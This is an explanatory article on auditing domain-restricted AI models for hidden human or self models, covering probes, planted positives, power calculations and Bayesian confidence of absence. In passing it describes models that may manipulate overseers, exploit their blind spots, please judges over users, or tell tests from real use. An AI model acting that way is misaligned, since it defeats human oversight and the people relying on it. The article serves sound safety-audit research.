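# Inferring that a model lacks knowledge when probes find nothing: calibration on planted positives

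## What is claimed when a model is said to lack human or self models?

A domain-restricted model is an AI model whose developers limit its training data to one subject, such as chemistry or mathematics, so that it should learn the subject without learning about people or about itself. To check whether the restriction worked, auditors can search the numbers the model computes between input and output for signs of the unwanted knowledge. If they find none, the knowledge may be absent or the search may have missed it, and they cannot tell which from the empty search alone. Laboratories that test water for lead have the same problem, so they add known amounts of lead to clean samples and count how often the instrument detects it. Auditors can similarly put known amounts of knowledge about people into copies of the model and measure how often their method detects it. They can then use that rate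 to judge how strongly an empty search of the original suggests that the knowledge is absent. No published audit appears to carry out this whole inference, although many of its parts exist separately.

### Why some researchers want models that know nothing about people

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on language models specialised to a single domain, proposes a design rule of "intentional exclusion", under which the critical engineering decisions are what to leave out of the training data, which queries to refuse and which outputs to prevent. Leaving knowledge out is a different safeguard from refusing to voice it. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data, the research group EleutherAI points out that users can often break a refusal, but a model that never learned how to make a bomb is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it answers every question. EleutherAI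 adds that some developers report filtering for safety without describing their methods, how much they removed or how it affected the model. An outside auditor therefore cannot establish that a model lacks knowledge from the developer's account of the data alone.

In 2019 Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, urged safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without human models, meaning learned models of what people want, approve of or would do. Their first reason was that such systems allow more independent audits. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and its makers test it on data from made-up cities and like the designs. If the system has learned only about transit, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, the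 design may suit the judges better than the passengers, and the judges cannot easily tell because they are using their own approval to measure quality. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, so that a high mark reflects skill at exams more than knowledge of the material.

Their second reason was that bugs will probably make a first system differ from its intended design, and the harm a faulty system does depends partly on what it knows. An error that reverses the sign of an objective about human preferences yields a system that works against those preferences, whereas the same error in an objective about abstract puzzles has little to do with human welfare. A faulty system with a good psychological model of its operators could also predict their mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook.

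Garrabrant later emphasized a different argument in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant argued that overseers might, after years of work, learn to distinguish a model that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but had no such hope for distinguishing legitimate thought about people from manipulation. On this view, it is safer to keep people out of the model's thinking altogether, because overseers could enforce that boundary. The argument depends heavily on being able to establish, by inspecting the model's internals, that they contain nothing about people.

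Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged a serious difficulty, which is that even an abstract task, such as a puzzle, reveals some information about its designer, and more if the designer tuned it to stand in for some human concern. In the comments on their essay, Shah objected that avoiding human models makes a system less useful. People want only a few of the ways a system could behave, and picking those out takes information, which Shah counted in bits, each one halving the remaining possibilities. A system that has many bits about what people want, and interprets them correctly, already understands people rather well, while a system that has few will be less useful. Shah also thought the point about audits was weaker than it looked, since a design that satisfies its judges must contain at least some information about their preferences.

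In Bensinger's transcript, Shah and Garrabrant raised a drawback that the essay had not mentioned. When people supervise how a system reasons, and not only its results, the system learns about its supervisors, so a developer who avoids human models also gives up much of that supervision. Shah still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, and Garrabrant admitted he was unsure which of the two approaches is riskier. They did not settle whether systems without human models are worth building. Anyone who builds one still has to find out whether human models were successfully excluded, and the leak that Kumar and Garrabrant described is a reason to doubt it.

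There are similar arguments for keeping a model ignorant of itself. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), a blog essay, proposes deleting documents that could teach a model about its own internal workings, to help prevent self-awareness. It also proposes deleting documents about techniques for detecting misaligned systems. It suggests that these deletions might barely reduce general capability, but this is a guess. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would only compute probabilities for answers to questions and would have no situational awareness or persistent goals. The paper also examines how such a system might acquire the properties of an agent despite its design.

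Experiments give some reason to care what a model reads about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) increased the share of synthetic documents about AI in a model's training data. Extra documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour noticeably more common, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects without removing them. The change in behaviour could mean that the model applied the documents to itself or that it simply imitated the characters in them.

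### From a trace to a usable model

In an audit, a human model is internal information the model can use about how people think, judge or behave. A self model is internal information about what the model itself is, how it behaves or what situation it is in. The breadth of both definitions causes problems.

The related term "world model" has the same problem. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and offer criteria instead. Treat the network's input as an observation of some world, and let α be the process that turns the world into data. Let f₁ be the part of the network that turns an input into internal activations, and φ a function that reduces the world to a simpler description. The activations contain a world model if some function g recovers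 that description from them:

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Both φ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Otherwise one could always meet the condition by choosing any g and defining φ to match. For the world model to count as "learned", there must also be no function as simple as g that recovers the description from the raw input. If there is one, the information was already easy to recover from the input, so finding it in the activations shows little about what the network has computed.

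The last condition matters for chemistry, where data can carry a statistical trace of human choices. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (2025), Blevins and Quigley trained a classifier to identify a molecule's author from its structure, choosing among 1,815 prolific authors in the public database ChEMBL. The classifier's top five guesses included a correct author 60% of the time, against about 0.15% for guesses based only on how often each author appears. They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule would act on a protein, given only the author probabilities and the protein's identity. It scored 0.652 on AUROC, the chance that a random positive case is ranked above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). A model with direct access to the structure scored 0.656. The close scores are weaker evidence that models rely on authorship than they seem, because Blevins and Quigley also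 found that the author probabilities preserve a good deal of the structure.

In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) found similar traces in five materials tasks, where chemical descriptors predicted author, journal and publication year well above chance. The usefulness of these traces for predicting material properties varied. For perovskite solar cells, a model that received only the predicted bibliographic details identified the most efficient devices with 0.900 accuracy, compared with 0.899 for a model that received the composition. For battery capacity, the bibliographic model did no better than always predicting the average. Both studies trained classifiers to identify authors, but neither examined the internals of a chemistry model to see whether it represents them. They show that a model could learn the trace, which is a much weaker claim than that a chemistry model has a human model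 in any interesting sense.

A stronger kind of human model represents an individual person's state. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked the sentiment of the review, which they treat as a model of the writer's state of mind. A representation of what the writer believes, as distinct from what is true, would be about as strong. A still stronger kind is general knowledge of how people judge and err that lets a model predict, for example, which flaw in a design a reviewer will overlook.

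Self models vary in the same way. A model might represent only that language models exist, or it might represent its own present situation. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses "situational awareness" for the ability to reason about one's own context, deployment setting and role. This ability includes telling a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers on the activations separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model examined. The first paper warns that familiarity with well-known test questions could produce some such signals. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) provides evidence that models can use the information. Pushing a model's activations along the direction that separates tests from real use changed its performance on three other tasks,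 whereas random pushes had no effect.

Access to one's own internal states is stronger still. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for it by inserting the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and observing whether the model reported it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes detected and named the concept, but the ability was highly unreliable.

| Grade | Human model | Self model |
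|---|---|---|
| Weak | A statistical trace of human choices, such as a laboratory's habits | Facts about AI systems, with no link to the model's own case |
| Middle | A representation of one person's feelings or beliefs | A representation of the model's present situation, such as being under test |
| Strong | Knowledge of how people judge and err, usable for predicting them | Knowledge of the model's own states and behaviour, usable for reporting or planning |

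The sentence "this model lacks a human model" is neither true nor false until someone states which grade of human model they mean. A chemistry model that has absorbed the habits of particular laboratories has a human model in the weak sense and may well have none in the strong sense. Two auditors could agree on every measurement of it and still report opposite findings. Shah made a similar point to Garrabrant, insisting on a scale from 0 to 10 because a yes-or-no framing leads people to say too many wrong things. A number on a scale is still too vague for an audit. Auditors have to specify the property precisely enough that another team could look for the same one.

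### Probes, null results and planted positives

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. At each stage of the computation, called a layer, they form a long list, z. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from z. To train one, auditors run the model on inputs for which they already know the answer, such as reviews by pleased and angry customers, and record z for each. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that w · z + b is high for the pleased customers and low for the angry ones. The probe's score for the model measures how well this quantity separates the two groups on inputs that were not used to choose the weights.

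Questioning a model instead of probing it is a poor way to find out what it knows, because a model that answers badly may still hold the information. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that rewriting the prompts left a model unable to say whether it was being tested, while a probe trained on the original format still scored an AUROC of at least 0.98.

A null result is a probe score that does not pass the threshold the auditors set in advance for reporting a detection. It applies to one probe, at one layer, with one set of inputs. Whether it is evidence about the model depends on how the same probe scores when the knowledge is present. To measure that, the auditors need cases where they know it is present.

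A planted positive is a copy of the model, or an item within a copy, into which the auditors have deliberately put known knowledge, for example by training the copy further on documents about people. If the copy did learn what the documents contained, a null result on it is a miss. The probe's sensitivity is the share of planted positives it detects. Inserting a concept directly into the activations, as in the introspection experiments, is also a kind of planting and gives the experimenter very exact control, but the model has not learned a concept added while it is running. The auditors are mainly concerned with incidental knowledge, which a model picks up from its ordinary training without anyone intending it, and planting by further training comes closer to that.

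### An invented chemistry model

Suppose a company trains a language model only on chemistry and materials data: molecular structures, reaction records, measured properties, and laboratory notes with the names removed. The company wants to announce that its model has no human model. Its auditors know that molecular structures alone can reveal a laboratory's habits, so they do not try to rule out the weak grade. They ask whether the model represents what the experimenter believed, in particular whether the experimenter expected a reaction to work, separately from whether it did. They build a probe from notes by hopeful and doubtful experimenters, matched so that equal numbers of reactions succeeded in each group, and its score falls below the threshold.

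To get from this null result to a stated confidence that the representation is absent, the auditors need five premises.

1. **The probe works on plants.** The auditors train copies of the model on added material about experimenters and their expectations. The probe detects the representation in those copies and seldom reports it in copies without the material. If it fails here, a null result on the original carries no weight.
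2. **The detection rate is well estimated.** A handful of copies could all give a detection by luck. The auditors need enough of them, made independently enough, to say how far the true sensitivity might lie below the observed share.
3. **The planted amounts cover the amount that matters.** A probe that catches a copy trained on a whole library about chemists may miss one trained on a few pages. The plants have to reach down to the smallest amount that the auditors want to exclude.
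4. **The auditors state a prior.** This is the probability, before the probe result, that the model has the representation, and in what amount. The same null result leaves more doubt about a model whose data include candid laboratory notes than about one that saw only crystal structures.
5. **Planted knowledge resembles incidental knowledge.** The probe must detect what the model picked up by accident as often as it detects the same amount of planted knowledge. This is the representativeness assumption.

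Given all five premises, the rules of probability give the probability that the model lacks the representation, at or above a stated amount. Some premises take much more work to establish than others. The auditors can keep improving the second and third by making more copies and testing a wider range of amounts, for as long as their budget lasts. The prior has to come from other sources, chiefly the training data and experience with other models. However many copies the auditors make, every copy is trained on documents that someone wrote or chose to teach it about experimenters, whereas anything the original learned about experimenters came from hints in records about something else.

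## When does a probe find nothing although knowledge is there?

A probe can miss knowledge that a model has if the auditors look in the wrong layer, use an unsuitable classifier or inputs, or have too few examples to distinguish a real difference from chance.

### One probe run, step by step

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a very simple probe to test whether 25 language models represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They took sentences with known labels, such as "These dogs like to jump" (grammatical) and "These dogs likes to jump" (ungrammatical), and ran them through each model. For each sentence, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer at one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). They usually chose the final full stop or question mark, because by then the model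 has processed the whole sentence.

Li and Kim then fitted the probe to 1,600 sentences from a typical set of 2,000. They set the weights w to the average activation for the grammatical sentences minus the average for the ungrammatical ones. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if w · z is above zero. They scored it on the other 400 sentences, because a probe partly fits accidental features of the sentences it was fitted to.

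Finally, Li and Kim measured what the procedure scores when there is nothing to learn. They shuffled the labels of the fitting sentences, so that "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" no longer meant anything, and fitted the probe again. They ran the real and shuffled versions 100 times each on different random samples. They counted a success only if the real probes beat the shuffled ones by a statistically significant amount and by at least 5% on average. To choose this threshold, they probed the word just before the two sentences of a pair diverge, where there is no grammatical difference to find. The results there ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%, so a 5% threshold left a margin.

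The auditors of the invented chemistry model would similarly take their notes by hopeful and doubtful experimenters, refit the probe many times with the labels shuffled, and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of those refits exceed. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% but does not determine the miss rate, because the shuffled data contain no signal for the probe to miss.

### Where a run can lose the signal

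A probe can find almost nothing in a model's early layers even when later layers hold the information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small language model some logical premises and a candidate conclusion, and probed for whether the conclusion followed. The probe's AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance, was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16.

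Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, found a different pattern when probing for words that mark a person's gender, race, religion or age. They scanned every layer in eight cases where only some sentences contained such a word. The best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of them, and it was never the last. A word like "woman" is available as soon as the model reads it, whereas the model has to work out whether a conclusion follows. Scanning all the layers takes little compute, but the highest of thirty scores will pass a threshold meant for a single score far too often. Auditors therefore have to run the same search on the shuffled data, which raises the threshold and loses some of the power that the scan gained.

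The encoding may also be non-linear. A linear probe can only multiply the activations by weights and add up the results. Suppose some internal quantity is near zero for doubtful notes and either far above or far below zero for hopeful ones. The quantity distinguishes the two groups, but no single cutoff separates them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a case, in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

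A more powerful classifier may detect knowledge that a simpler one misses, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a probe able to fit almost anything can produce a positive result whatever the representation contains. Flexible probes can also miss more signals than linear ones. Hai and Li tested a linear probe and two non-linear probes in 72 settings. The linear probe detected the signal in 69, and the non-linear ones in 46 and 53, because with about 300 examples, noise hurt them more than flexibility helped. The comparison somewhat favours the linear probe, since marked words are very easy for it to detect.

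A probe can miss knowledge that a model has if the inputs don't require the model to use it. Villuri and colleagues showed this by removing the premises and leaving only the candidate conclusion. When false conclusions swapped the roles of two things in the true one, the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The model's ability to check a conclusion hadn't changed, but without premises it had nothing to check the conclusion against. In the chemistry audit, a probe could miss knowledge for the same reason if the laboratory notes list only temperatures and yields.

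Sometimes a control removes the signal that a probe is meant to detect. *Excess Separability* (2026) presents a probe for whether a model saw a benchmark's test questions during training. The analyst splits reference texts on some surface feature to build a baseline, which the method then subtracts. Replacing a well-chosen feature with a loosely related one reduced power from 0.825 to 0.450, while the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 0.050. The paper calls this failure benign because it makes the instrument "blind, not wrong". That is reasonable for someone who wants to avoid false accusations of contamination. But the failure is dangerous for an auditor who wants to infer absence, because the probe can miss knowledge that is there, and checking the false-alarm rate will not reveal this.

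Finally, a probe may miss knowledge because there are too few examples. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, compared how well probes could tell past tense from present using BERT and the older GloVe, two systems that turn text into numbers. Accuracy was higher with BERT, but 1,024 test sentences were too few to show this reliably, while 4,096 were enough. A larger sample does not always help. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes an inconclusive experiment on refusals by a Llama model. The researchers considered repeating it with a larger sample, but first calculated from saved data what that could detect. They found that no feasible sample size would settle the question, because one of the quantities they were measuring had already reached its limit.

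### Signal purity

Hai and Li worked out how much a probe can detect when only some of the inputs carry the signal. They call the share of inputs that carry it "signal purity". In their experiments, a marked sentence mentions, for example, a man or a woman, and its label is that person's group. An unmarked sentence has the same wording but uses "person" or "individual" instead, and its label is random. Hai and Li describe an auditor who tests the same model for gender information on three sets of sentences. The AUC is 1.0 when every sentence contains a marker, 0.70 when about seven in ten contain none, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer markers.

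Their theory needs two quantities. The separation s is the distance between the centres of the two groups of marked inputs in activation space, measured in units of the spread within each group. The purity can be written p. Hai and Li assume that both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and that the unmarked inputs lie midway between them. The highest AUC that any linear probe can reach is then exactly

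AUC = p² · Φ(s/√2) + 2p(1 − p) · Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − p)²/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula follows from drawing one input at random from each group. With probability p² both are marked, their average scores differ by s, and the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). With probability 2p(1 − p) only one is marked, so the gap is half as large. With probability (1 − p)² neither is marked and the ranking is a coin toss. Under these assumptions non-linear probes cannot do better either, because the unmarked inputs contain nothing for them to find.

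To turn this into a detection threshold, one has to know how much the AUC varies by luck. If there is no signal, the AUC on n held-out inputs, half from each group, has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). A test with a chosen false-alarm rate and power needs the true AUC to exceed 0.5 by z₁ + z₂ of these standard deviations, where z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate and z₂ on the power. When s and p are small, the purity law gives an excess of about ps/(2√π). Setting the two equal gives the smallest purity that the test can reliably detect:

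p* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

The paper's abstract states this with a plain n, which could be read as the size of the whole dataset. In the theorem, n counts only the held-out inputs used for scoring.

Suppose the chemistry auditors accept 5% false alarms (z₁ = 1.645), want 80% power (z₂ = 0.842), and expect a separation of 1. With 400 held-out notes, 200 hopeful and 200 doubtful, the formula gives a detectable purity of 5.1/20, or about 25%. If fewer than a quarter of the notes bring out the model's representation of what the experimenter expected, the audit will probably miss it. With 10,000 held-out notes, the detectable purity falls to about 5%. Halving it takes four times as many notes.

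The short formula holds only for small separations. At s = 1 it is close enough to the full law, which gives 26% for 400 notes. At s = 10 the short formula gives 2.5%, but the full law gives 7.5%. Once s exceeds about 6, the probe ranks nearly every pair with a marked input correctly, so greater separation no longer helps and p* settles near (z₁ + z₂)/√(3n). An auditor who used the short formula at such separations would greatly overestimate what the audit could detect.

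The full law still describes the best possible probe, whereas a real one has to learn its weights from limited data. On artificial data with a known separation, Hai and Li found that trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical purity. If the same factor applied to the 400 notes, between half and two thirds of them would have to carry the signal. Cross-validation, in which each input is used in turn for fitting and for scoring, would also make the auditors' AUC vary more under pure chance. Hai and Li measured an increase of 17 to 31% in their tests and widened their threshold by 40% to be safe.

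Hai and Li then tested the law on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, using four kinds of marker with each model, for 24 combinations. When every sentence was marked, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24, although the separations ranged from about 8 to 40. With 30% of 300 sentences marked, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the law's maximum of 0.755. They measured each separation once, on fully marked data, and used it to predict the AUC at nine purities. The average error was 0.015 for a typical combination and 0.048 for the worst.

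Of the 216 points on these curves, 162 passed the detection test. The other 54 were null results, even though the same probe had separated the groups perfectly in those models when every sentence was marked. Hai and Li conclude that a null result below the threshold should be reported as "underpowered," not "unbiased." Likewise, an auditor who has found nothing should not say that a model has no human models until a calculation like this shows that the run could have detected one.

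The law is less helpful for choosing the numbers to put into it. Hai and Li probed for words in the sentence, which any language model processes, so their separations are weak evidence of how clearly a chemistry model would represent an experimenter's hopes. The separation also depends on how the sentences are written. It fell by about half when another model paraphrased the stock sentences, and for gender in Qwen it fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

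Purity is also hard to count, because sentences without explicit markers may still carry gender information. A probe trained on the gender markers could partly tell stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones in unmarked sentences, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.87. The auditors could assume s = 1, as above, but it would be better to measure the separation in copies of the model that they know have the representation.

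### How large an effect can a null result exclude?

A power calculation gives the size of effect that a run is likely to detect. After a null result, auditors also want to know how large an effect is still consistent with the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) answered this for a different question, whether language models can report changes to their own activations. The experiments resemble the earlier ones in which Claude models sometimes named a concept that researchers had inserted. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models in some trials, left them unchanged in matched sham trials, and asked the model each time whether its computation had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the answers distinguished real changes from shams with an AUC of about 0.5007.

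One possible explanation is that the procedure could not have registered a correct report. To test this, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report such changes and put it through the same pipeline, using 100 alterations that had not appeared in its training. The copy reported a change in all 100 altered trials and no change in all 100 sham trials. This planted positive shows that the pipeline registers a strong ability to report, at least for the kind of alteration the copy was trained on. It does not show how often the pipeline would miss a weak ability, and estimating a detection rate takes many plants.

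The equivalence test deals with weak effects. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict this. Failing to find a contradiction proves little, because a small study can miss a real effect. An equivalence test instead assumes that the true AUC differs from chance by at least a margin δ, which the researcher sets. It consists of two tests, one of the hypothesis that the true AUC is at least 0.5 + δ and one of the hypothesis that it is at most 0.5 − δ. If the data reject both, the researcher can conclude that the true AUC lies inside the margin.

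Ferrara calculated the smallest margin for which the data reject both hypotheses, rather than choosing one beforehand. This margin was 0.11 percentage points at the usual 5% level and 0.15 points at the much stricter 0.01% level. The wider margin puts the true AUC between 0.4985 and 0.5015. Another measure of discrimination, d′, was slightly above zero, and its 95% interval excluded zero. An ordinary significance test would therefore have detected an effect, but the equivalence test shows that it is too small to be useful.

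The bound is based on only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which supplied all 11,216 pairs. In the battery that covered all eight, no model had more than 94 complete pairs. The result also depends on how unreadable answers are scored. Ferrara dropped them, but counting them as no evidence of a change moves d′ from +0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift about 32 times the size of the original estimate. Neither result is evidence that the models can report the changes, but an error margin calculated under one scoring rule does not include the uncertainty about which rule to use.

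*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on modelling emotional responses to sound, shows why a positive control cannot replace a large enough sample. It includes a search for a physiological effect in individual people. The positive controls worked, and the search found nothing, but a power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper warns that such a result "can still be a negative result about nothing at all".

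The chemistry auditors can set an upper limit in the same way. Suppose their probe scores an AUC of 0.52 on 400 held-out notes, below the detection threshold of about 0.55. The standard deviation is about 0.029, so the upper 95% limit is 0.52 + 1.645 × 0.029, or roughly 0.57. The best possible probe would score that if s were 1 and a quarter of the notes carried the signal, so the null result does little to rule out the representation. A null result from 10,000 notes, with a score of 0.502, would lower the upper limit to about 0.51 and rule out much more.

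### Asking the model instead

Ferrara's null result is about the models' answers. In the two models that Ferrara also probed, the activations contained the information missing from the answers. Linear probes at the altered layer distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and they made no errors at the deeper layers that Ferrara tested. The test sets had only 48 items. Probes refitted on shuffled labels reached 12.5 points above chance about one time in twenty, so a probe with a true accuracy of 60% would usually have produced a null result. But none of the 200 shuffled refits for each model scored as high as the real probe.

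In every readable trial, Qwen reported no change, so its yes-or-no answers contained no information. But its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.620 after a real change and 0.858 after a sham, and separated the two with an AUC of 0.647. A probe that recorded only the answers would have missed this difference.

Villuri and colleagues found a similar gap with their logic problems. Their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, judged 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and answered YES to every one, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe trained on other logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. Part of that came from how plausible a conclusion sounded by itself, since the probe still reached 0.817 without the premises.

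Most of the signal was available without looking at the activations. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The difference between the logits for YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, but the YES logit was higher in every trial. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff to a value fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008. "Hidden knowledge" is therefore a misleading name for much of what a probe adds to a model's answers.

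Asking is even less reliable with a domain-restricted model. A model trained only on chemistry data may never have seen a question about what an experimenter hoped for, so it could fail to answer one even if it represents the hope. Probing avoids that problem, but a weak probe score can be hard to interpret. Villuri and colleagues also gave the small model the moves of an ant on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a stated position. For paths of four to six moves, the probe's AUC was 0.581 and the logits' was 0.538. They treat this as a case where there is nothing to find. But on 1,600 independent trials, split evenly, chance alone would seldom produce an AUC above 0.53, so the model may have weakly represented the ant's position. For paths of two or three moves, the probe's AUC was 0.704.

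## How does a detection rate become confidence of absence?

To turn a probe's detection rate into a probability that the model lacks the knowledge, auditors also need the probe's false-alarm rate and a prior judgement of how likely the model is to have it.

### When an empty search counts as evidence

Altman and Bland, in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), objected to doctors calling a clinical trial "negative" because it found no significant difference between two treatments. They described a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If one treatment had been better by the amount they considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were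 compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

An empty search is evidence of absence whenever it is less likely with the thing present than with the thing absent, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too strong as a general rule. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If someone looks for bear tracks and finds none, that is some evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left tracks. The argument fails if nobody looked. It also fails if a friend staying in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, since the snow would then look the same either way. Similarly, a probe's null result is evidence that a model lacks the knowledge only if the probe's miss rate is lower than the chance of a null result in a model without it.

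Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* objects to a probabilistic account on which absence of evidence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. Geologists who study the distant past seldom have such expectations but still argue from missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are justified because the argument gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. But Stephens's condition doesn't require a high expectation. A search with a 10% chance of success still provides evidence when it fails, though very little, as long as false alarms are rarer than that. An audit has to work out how much evidence a failed search provides.

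### Updating the odds

Let m be the probe's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. A model with the knowledge gives a null result with probability m, and a model without it does so with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of presence after a null result is

P(present | null) = m × P(present) / P(null)

and the probability of absence is

P(absent | null) = (1 − f) × P(absent) / P(null)

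Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(null), which leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × m / (1 − f)

The odds of presence are the probability of presence divided by the probability of absence, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 20% means odds of 1/4. The factor m/(1 − f) is the likelihood ratio of the null result. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

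The bleeding trial is an example of the second case. It would have missed the worthwhile difference 95% of the time. With the usual 5% significance level, it would also have found nothing 95% of the time if there had been no difference. The ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the result was no evidence about whether a difference of that size existed.

Suppose the chemistry auditors know that their probe detects 90% of models that represent the experimenter's expectations and falsely flags 5% of models that don't. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. If the auditors thought presence and absence equally likely beforehand, a negative result lowers the probability of presence from 50% to 9.5%. If they were already 90% sure of presence because of the training data, the same result lowers it only to 49%.

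High sensitivity alone does not make a null result evidence of absence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same likelihood ratio to tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 when it fails. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure is uninformative. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five independent failures cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 7.6, while a single failure of the first procedure cuts them by a factor of 9. Kaur adds that laboratories routinely build reference models on which they could measure sensitivity, but almost never publish the result.

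*CleanScore* (2026), an audit of test contamination, did publish rates of this kind. It tests whether a model has an unfair advantage on the public versions of benchmark questions. In simulations with 200 audited questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the paper's full decision rule detected a planted advantage of ten percentage points only 5% of the time, and it reported an advantage at most 0.4% of the time when none was planted. A null result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, and would lower a 50% probability of such an advantage to about 49%. A less demanding criterion, which used only the audit's main interval, detected the same advantage in 96% of the simulations. Because a null result under the full rule gives almost no evidence of absence, the researchers registered a larger audit.

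Weak null results can also accumulate unnoticed. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues re-examined 15 effects from a project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The project counted 11 of them as successful replications because neither the original study nor the repeat was significant. Pawel and colleagues instead calculated Bayes factors, here the ratio of the data's likelihood under no effect to its likelihood under some effect. Only one of the 15 effects had a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect in both studies. A Bayes factor also depends on the effect size assumed under the alternative hypothesis, so Pawel and colleagues advise choosing that assumption before collecting the data.

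Veterinary authorities use this calculation to support claims that a country is free of a cattle disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Authorities work out how often their testing programme would detect an infection present at a low, stated level, then combine that rate with a prior to get the probability of freedom from infection. They usually treat the false-alarm rate as zero, because they investigate every positive test until they have confirmed or dismissed it. AI auditors could do the same, though almost all the difficulty is in the miss rate. Treating the false-alarm rate as zero would lower their likelihood ratio by only 5%, since they would divide by 1 instead of 0.95.

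### The miss rate is itself an estimate

Suppose the chemistry auditors make 30 copies of the model, plant the same amount of material about experimenters in each, and run their probe, which finds the material in all 30. The observed miss rate, m, is therefore zero, and the formula gives a zero probability of presence, whatever the prior. Thirty copies can't justify that certainty, because a probe that misses the material in one model in fifty would still find it in all 30 more than half the time.

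The auditors can instead ask how high the true miss rate could be before such a clean result became surprising. If the copies are independent, the probability of no misses in n copies is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the exact 95% upper bound:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 copies the bound is 9.5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. Even at n = 20 the rule gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. The paper applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which nobody had suffered a major injury to a blood vessel. The highest injury rate still compatible with the data ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

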